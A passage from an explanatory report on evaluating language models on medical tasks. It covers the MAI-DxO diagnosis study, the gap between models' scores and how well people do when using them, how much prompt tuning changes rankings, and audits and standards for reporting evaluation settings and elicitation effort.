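| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |

The MAI-DxO scaffold contributed little to the lead over physicians. GPT-5 alone was 42.8 points ahead of the physicians who had references, and MAI-DxO added 4.3. For o3 in 2025, a single panel added 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but combining several panels did produce a significant gain. MAI-DxO helped weaker models much more, and the average gain across all the models in the 2025 study was 11 points. A leaderboard that used only the plain prompt would therefore have shown the weaker models further behind than they were with the scaffold.

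MAI-DxO had a larger effect on cost, cutting the amount GPT-5 spent on each case by about a third. In one case described by DoNews, a patient had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. With MAI-DxO, GPT-5 linked the gum problems to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test.

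The comparison between MAI-DxO and the bare models pits a tuned system against models at default settings. Nori and colleagues gave every bare model the same minimal prompt, which they describe as a basis for fair comparison across model families. It instructed the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and did not mention cost. MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money, and its designers had developed it with physicians on 248 of the 304 cases. It did save money relative to the minimal prompt, but adding one sentence to that prompt asking the model to avoid unnecessary tests might have achieved some of the same savings, and the comparison can't show how much.

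In 2025, Nori and colleagues tested 21 generalist physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They barred the physicians from search engines, language models and all other outside resources because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Few of the physicians would accept those conditions in practice. The best of them solved 41% of cases, while GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, solved 49.3% with the minimal prompt.

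Two other features of the 2025 design probably made little difference, although they look unfair. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. The models generally did better on those 56, so using the same cases for everyone would have widened the gap. o3 graded the diagnoses and was also the model inside the best version of MAI-DxO. But when physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people, their grades differed from o3's on only five, and in four of those o3's grade had been too strict.

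In the 2026 version, physicians who could consult reference works and the internet scored 36.1%, compared with 22.3% for those who could not. That 13.8-point difference is about three times what MAI-DxO added to GPT-5. As a result, MAI-DxO was 3.7 times as accurate as physicians without references but only 2.3 times as accurate as those with them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was "more than twice as accurate", while the 2025 paper claimed it was four times as accurate as physicians who could not look anything up.

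A best-effort comparison would also give the physicians the support they have in a hospital, including specialists and colleagues. All the participants in both versions were generalists or emergency doctors who worked alone. Nori and colleagues ask whether evaluators should compare a model with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. These cases range across all of medicine, so no single doctor could be expected to know them all, and a family doctor would normally refer most of them. Nobody has yet measured how a team of specialists would do on this test.

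A comparison at equal cost favors the model. GPT-5 with MAI-DxO spent more per case than the physicians with references when it had no budget, but with a budget it spent less than half as much as they did and still solved 80.9% of cases. In 2025, Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents per case, so a comparison at equal compute would have held constant a negligible expense.

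The study provides much less evidence about intended use. Every patient in the New England Journal cases had a disease, so the test can't measure how often MAI-DxO would find illness in healthy people. The Gatekeeper also answers in clear clinical language, unlike many patients. The 2026 version added 325 cases of patients admitted through emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. Its lead shrank from 47 points to 33.5 on these more ordinary cases. As Antipov points out, all 15 researchers work for Microsoft and own its shares, so a replication by others would be useful. No adjustment tried so far has removed the lead over generalists working alone. How MAI-DxO compares with specialists or performs with real patients is still unknown. Microsoft plans to study the latter at a hospital in Boston, where patients will talk to the system while physicians assess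 them independently.

### A score that did not carry over

The clearest test of intended use is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to say what condition the person in the scenario might have and what level of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

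| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Adding a person to the conversation lowered the first figure by at least 60 points and the second by at least 12. People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure, though an evaluator who looked only at the models' own answers would have expected a large benefit.

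The conversations suggest that the knowledge was lost in two ways. Participants often left out details that the models needed, and the models often mentioned a relevant condition along with wrong ones, leaving the participant to choose. A benchmark can avoid the first problem by supplying the full scenario and the second by grading the model's own answer. When language models played the patients, the results did not predict the failures seen with real people.

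Because participants were randomly assigned, the comparison with the control group is strong evidence about these models and scenarios. It doesn't show how large the gap is today. The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms more or less fully. The three models are also far behind current ones, which may ask better questions. But a higher exam score wouldn't show that the gap had closed, because these models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario.

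### Two models that trade places

Suppose a hospital group tests two models, A and B, on 1,000 new exam questions. It first gives both the same short prompt and records one answer to each question. Then it spends a week tuning each model's prompt and settings on a separate set of questions. A does best with five solved examples, and B does best with long reasoning and a vote among five answers.

| Setting | Model A | Model B | Leader |
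|---|---|---|---|
| Same short prompt | 84% | 79% | A by 5 points |
| Best settings found for each | 86% | 90% | B by 4 points |

With 1,000 questions, neither model's lead is likely to be due to chance. The ranking reverses because the short prompt left an elicitation gap of at least 2 points for A and at least 11 for B.

Either developer could advertise a lead using only accurate numbers. B's developer could tune its own model, leave A on the short prompt and report a lead of 90% to 84%. A's developer could tune A, leave B on the short prompt and report a lead of 86% to 79%.

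Cost could change the result again. Suppose taking a vote among five of B's answers is too expensive, and B scores 87% with a single reasoned answer. Its lead over A would shrink to 1 point, which could easily be chance. If the group will pay for the full setup and build it into its software, it should choose B. If its doctors will type brief questions into a chat window, A looks like the better choice, but only a trial with those doctors could confirm it.

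## How to report elicitation effort

The hospital group could choose between its two models because it knew how much work had gone into tuning each one. Published studies usually don't report this, and many omit even the settings of the final test.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured these omissions in an audit of 18,574 papers. They searched OpenAlex, a large research catalog, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. A paper qualified if it tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen each title and abstract and to record what the paper disclosed. They also used it to process the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in machine-readable form.

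| What the full text discloses | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on (reasoning models only) | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the test | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools (models that can use them) | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

Abstracts were worse, as only 2.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed the reasoning mode. Medical papers gave dates more often than average (28%), but only 1.3% disclosed every setting that applied. The audit doesn't break down the reasoning-mode figure by field.

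To measure how far each tested model was behind the best one available, the audit's researchers had to assume that undated tests took place 180 days before publication. This gave a median gap of 10.45 points, on an index where Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Assuming a full year instead reduced the median gap to 3.83 points.

The audit can't show whether better settings would have changed any result, because nobody reran the tests. A study may have used excellent settings without reporting them, or reported everything and used a poor prompt. The percentages are also less certain than they look. Full text was available for only a quarter of the papers, half of them medical. Two people checked part of the AI's coding, but the reported agreement figures don't include the reasoning-mode or test-date fields.

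Developers' own results have similar gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. Of the 50,461 groups, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the token limit. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Developers probably disclose more than this, because the database draws on leaderboards and test software and may lack settings that appear only in a technical report. Google's report on MedGemma, for example, gives the temperature.

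Even a careful study can leave out important details. *Enhancing medical education with AI* (Bakhsh and Ageely, 2026) tested seven chatbots on 120 radiology questions. It reports the test dates and exact prompts, and states that the scores are a baseline without prompt tuning, not a ceiling. It also discloses that text questions were entered in batches of ten but image questions one at a time, which lets readers see that this difference may explain part of the gap between 95.2% on text and 64.5% on images. But the study used consumer apps at their default settings, and its methods section doesn't mention reasoning mode. It identifies the top scorer only as "Claude 4", which covers more than one model, and "ChatGPT-5 Plus" names a paid subscription rather than a model.

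### Settings and effort

Another team needs the settings of the final test to repeat it. Reporting how much effort went into choosing those settings helps readers judge how much better the model might do with different ones. Suppose two teams both score 88% with the same prompt and settings. One team wrote the prompt in five minutes and ran it once, while the other compared it with forty alternatives on separate questions and found nothing better. Only the second team has evidence that the elicitation gap is small.

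A report on effort should give the number of prompts and other settings tried, the questions used for tuning, and the computing and staff time spent. It should also state whether each model got the same treatment and whether scores were still rising when the work stopped.

For token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues have a simple measure of whether scores were still rising. They compare the score at the largest budget tested with the score at half that budget:

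g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. If a model scores 60.0% with 500,000 tokens and 61.5% with 1 million, g is 1.5 / log₁₀(2), or about 5, and a larger budget would probably raise the score further. In their own experiments, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, but none were on HealthBench Hard.

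Prompts are harder to measure this way. An evaluator can report the best tuning score after every few prompts, but that score tends to rise by chance alone as the evaluator tries more prompts. A flat record is more informative, because it means that additional prompts did not raise the best score even by chance.

### What the standards cover

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test an existing model on a practical task. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the reasoning mode, or the kind of capability it claims to measure. The checklist's separate specification has a different rule, based on model version and test date, and they acknowledge they haven't reconciled the two.

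TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, extends an older guideline for clinical prediction models to language models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks. Ghosh's team built Evaluation Cards, an online database that flags missing information in results that others have published.

Official guidance is also emerging. The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on it until March 31, 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), which built on that draft and still linked to it. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and UK.

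| Guidance | Written for | What it covers on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI v1.2 | Papers that test existing models on practical tasks | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy, sampling settings, runs per question |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Medical studies, especially of prediction models | 19 main items on development, validation and use; reasoning mode and tool access are out of scope, according to Gringras and Salahshoor |
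| STREAM v1 | Developers' reports on chemical and biological risks | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation techniques, results under other conditions |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results of any kind | At minimum, temperature and token limit; for AI agents, also the test software, plan and limits |
| METR's guidelines | Tests of autonomous agents | Separate tasks for tuning and scoring, repair of spurious failures |
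| AI Security Institute protocol | The Institute's own experiments | A baseline, a pilot study, protection against data leakage, a record of failures as well as successes |
| International Network guidance | Outside evaluators who run automated tests | A log of each change and its effect, discarded settings, separate tuning questions, reasoning effort, provider |

VERSIO-AI and Evaluation Cards mainly cover settings, while the Network's guidance covers elicitation effort most fully. It recommends that evaluators record what they changed, why, and how the change affected results, and that they list the settings they discarded. It also recommends grading every model's answers the same way, but allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

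The Network suggests exploring with two to five questions and, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the benchmark and taking the final score from the remaining 20–30%. Splitting MedQA's test set this way would be wasteful because it would leave fewer than 400 questions for the final score. An evaluator can instead tune on MedQA's separate training set and use the whole test set for the final score.

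### A complete record

In this invented example, a team reports that Model X scored 91.2% on MedQA and Model Y scored 88.9%. A full record of the test could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and access | X-2026-09-14 and Y-2.1, through the developers' APIs | The scores apply to the chat apps or to later versions |
| Test dates | November 9–10, 2026 | The scores describe the models at the time of publication |
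| Questions | All 1,273 test questions, four options, original order | The scores are comparable with five-option or free-text results |
| Prompt | One zero-shot prompt per model, full text attached | Any sensible prompt would give the same scores |
| Reasoning | On, high effort, 16,000-token limit; 9 of X's replies and 2 of Y's hit the limit and scored zero | Unfinished replies show a lack of knowledge |
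| Tools and scaffold | None, no web access | The models could look up the answers |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, one answer per question, one run | The scores come from a vote or the best of several runs |
| Grading | A program accepts the letter or the option's text; staff read every reply it marked wrong | Formatting errors count as medical errors |
| Uncertainty | X leads by 2.3 points, 95% interval 0.5 to 4.0 | The lead is exact |
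| Tuning questions | 300 from MedQA's training set | The prompts won by luck on the test questions |
| Settings tried | 12 for X and 3 for Y, all listed with their tuning scores | Both models got the same attention |
| Time and compute for tuning | X: three staff days, 10.8 million tokens; Y: half a day, 2.7 million | Anyone could get these scores without extra work |
| Best tuning score so far | X after 4, 8 and 12 settings: 89.3%, 91.0%, 91.3%; Y after 1, 2 and 3: 86.0%, 87.7%, 89.3% | Y's score is close to the best it can do |

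The information on effort in the last four rows weakens the conclusion that X is probably better, even though the interval for X's lead excludes zero. The team tried four times as many settings on X as on Y, and it stopped tuning Y while Y's score was still rising, after X's had nearly stopped. Some of Y's improvement may be luck, but its third setting was probably not just a lucky choice, because Y scored 88.9% on the new test questions, close to its tuning score of 89.3%.

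The record also shows that trying nine more settings on Y would settle the matter by giving both models the same number of attempts. This would take about 8 million tokens, assuming 3,000 per reply. Raising the token limit would make little difference, since X's score would have risen only to 91.9% even if all nine of its unfinished replies had been correct.

### Cost, secrecy and hidden settings

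Keeping a record this long takes work, and many medical studies come from small teams without a software engineer. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three essential items would add about two sentences to a paper. Most of the other fields take little work if the team uses test software that logs its settings automatically, as the International Network recommends, though the Network doesn't say which practices a small team should put first. Tuning takes the most work, but a team that must report its effort doesn't have to tune. Bakhsh and Ageely, for example, reported in one sentence that they had accepted each chatbot's first answer and optimized nothing.

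Some developers will want to keep a good prompt secret. For details that could help someone misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. They designed this for chemical and biological hazards, but it could also work for a commercially valuable medical prompt. The drawback is that other researchers still couldn't repeat the test. But a developer can disclose how many prompts it tried, and on which questions, without revealing the prompts.

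Evaluators can't report settings that a provider hides from them. A provider may compress a model to save money, reduce how much text it can handle or introduce a bug, all under the same model name. The Network advises evaluators to name the provider and to check first that results on a small exploratory set roughly match published scores. The two to five questions it suggests would catch only gross faults. A model that had dropped from 95% to 85% accuracy would still answer all five questions correctly 44% of the time (0.85⁵). A hundred questions would be a much better check, and repeating them after the main test could reveal a large change along the way. If a setting remains unknown, evaluators should record it as "unknown", because readers may take a blank to mean that the default applied.

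People also fill in checklists carelessly. A team could complete an item on prompting strategy with "we used zero-shot prompting" and leave out the prompt. This seems to happen often. In the 2026 audit, 71.9% of papers described a prompting strategy, but in an earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals (Ko et al., 2025), only 49.1% gave the exact prompt. Of those 159 papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 15.1% addressed the randomness of the model's answers. The audits cover different papers, so the comparison is rough, but authors seem to complete the easy items first. Journals could request material that readers can check, such as the prompt file, the scores of discarded settings and the model's full replies.

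### Do checklists change practice?

There is little direct evidence that reporting guidelines improve disclosure, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Gringras and Salahshoor studied papers in medicine and coding, partly because medicine has many reporting guidelines for AI studies and coding has much looser conventions. Medical papers gave a test date more often than coding papers (28% compared with 5%), but they disclosed every applicable setting less often (1.3% compared with 2.4%). If guidelines have helped, the benefit may be limited to familiar items such as dates, which medical researchers might have reported anyway.

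Reporting is better in leading journals. In the audit by Ko and colleagues, 50.9% of papers gave the date of the test. This may be because the editors are strict, or because careful authors are more likely to publish in those journals.

The share of papers that disclose every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026, while the share that give a test date showed no clear trend. VERSIO-AI can't have caused the rise, because it was published after the period it audited.

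Ghosh and colleagues argue that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, which is why Evaluation Cards extracts its information automatically. Model cards, the standard summaries that developers publish with their models, are an exception. But even a widely used form evidently doesn't guarantee that developers disclose more, since the average score on an index of developer transparency recently fell from 58 to 40, according to figures that Gringras and Salahshoor cite.

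Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028 but acknowledge that the repeat won't show whether checklists caused any improvement. A journal could test this by requiring a full record from a random half of its submissions and comparing what the two groups disclose.
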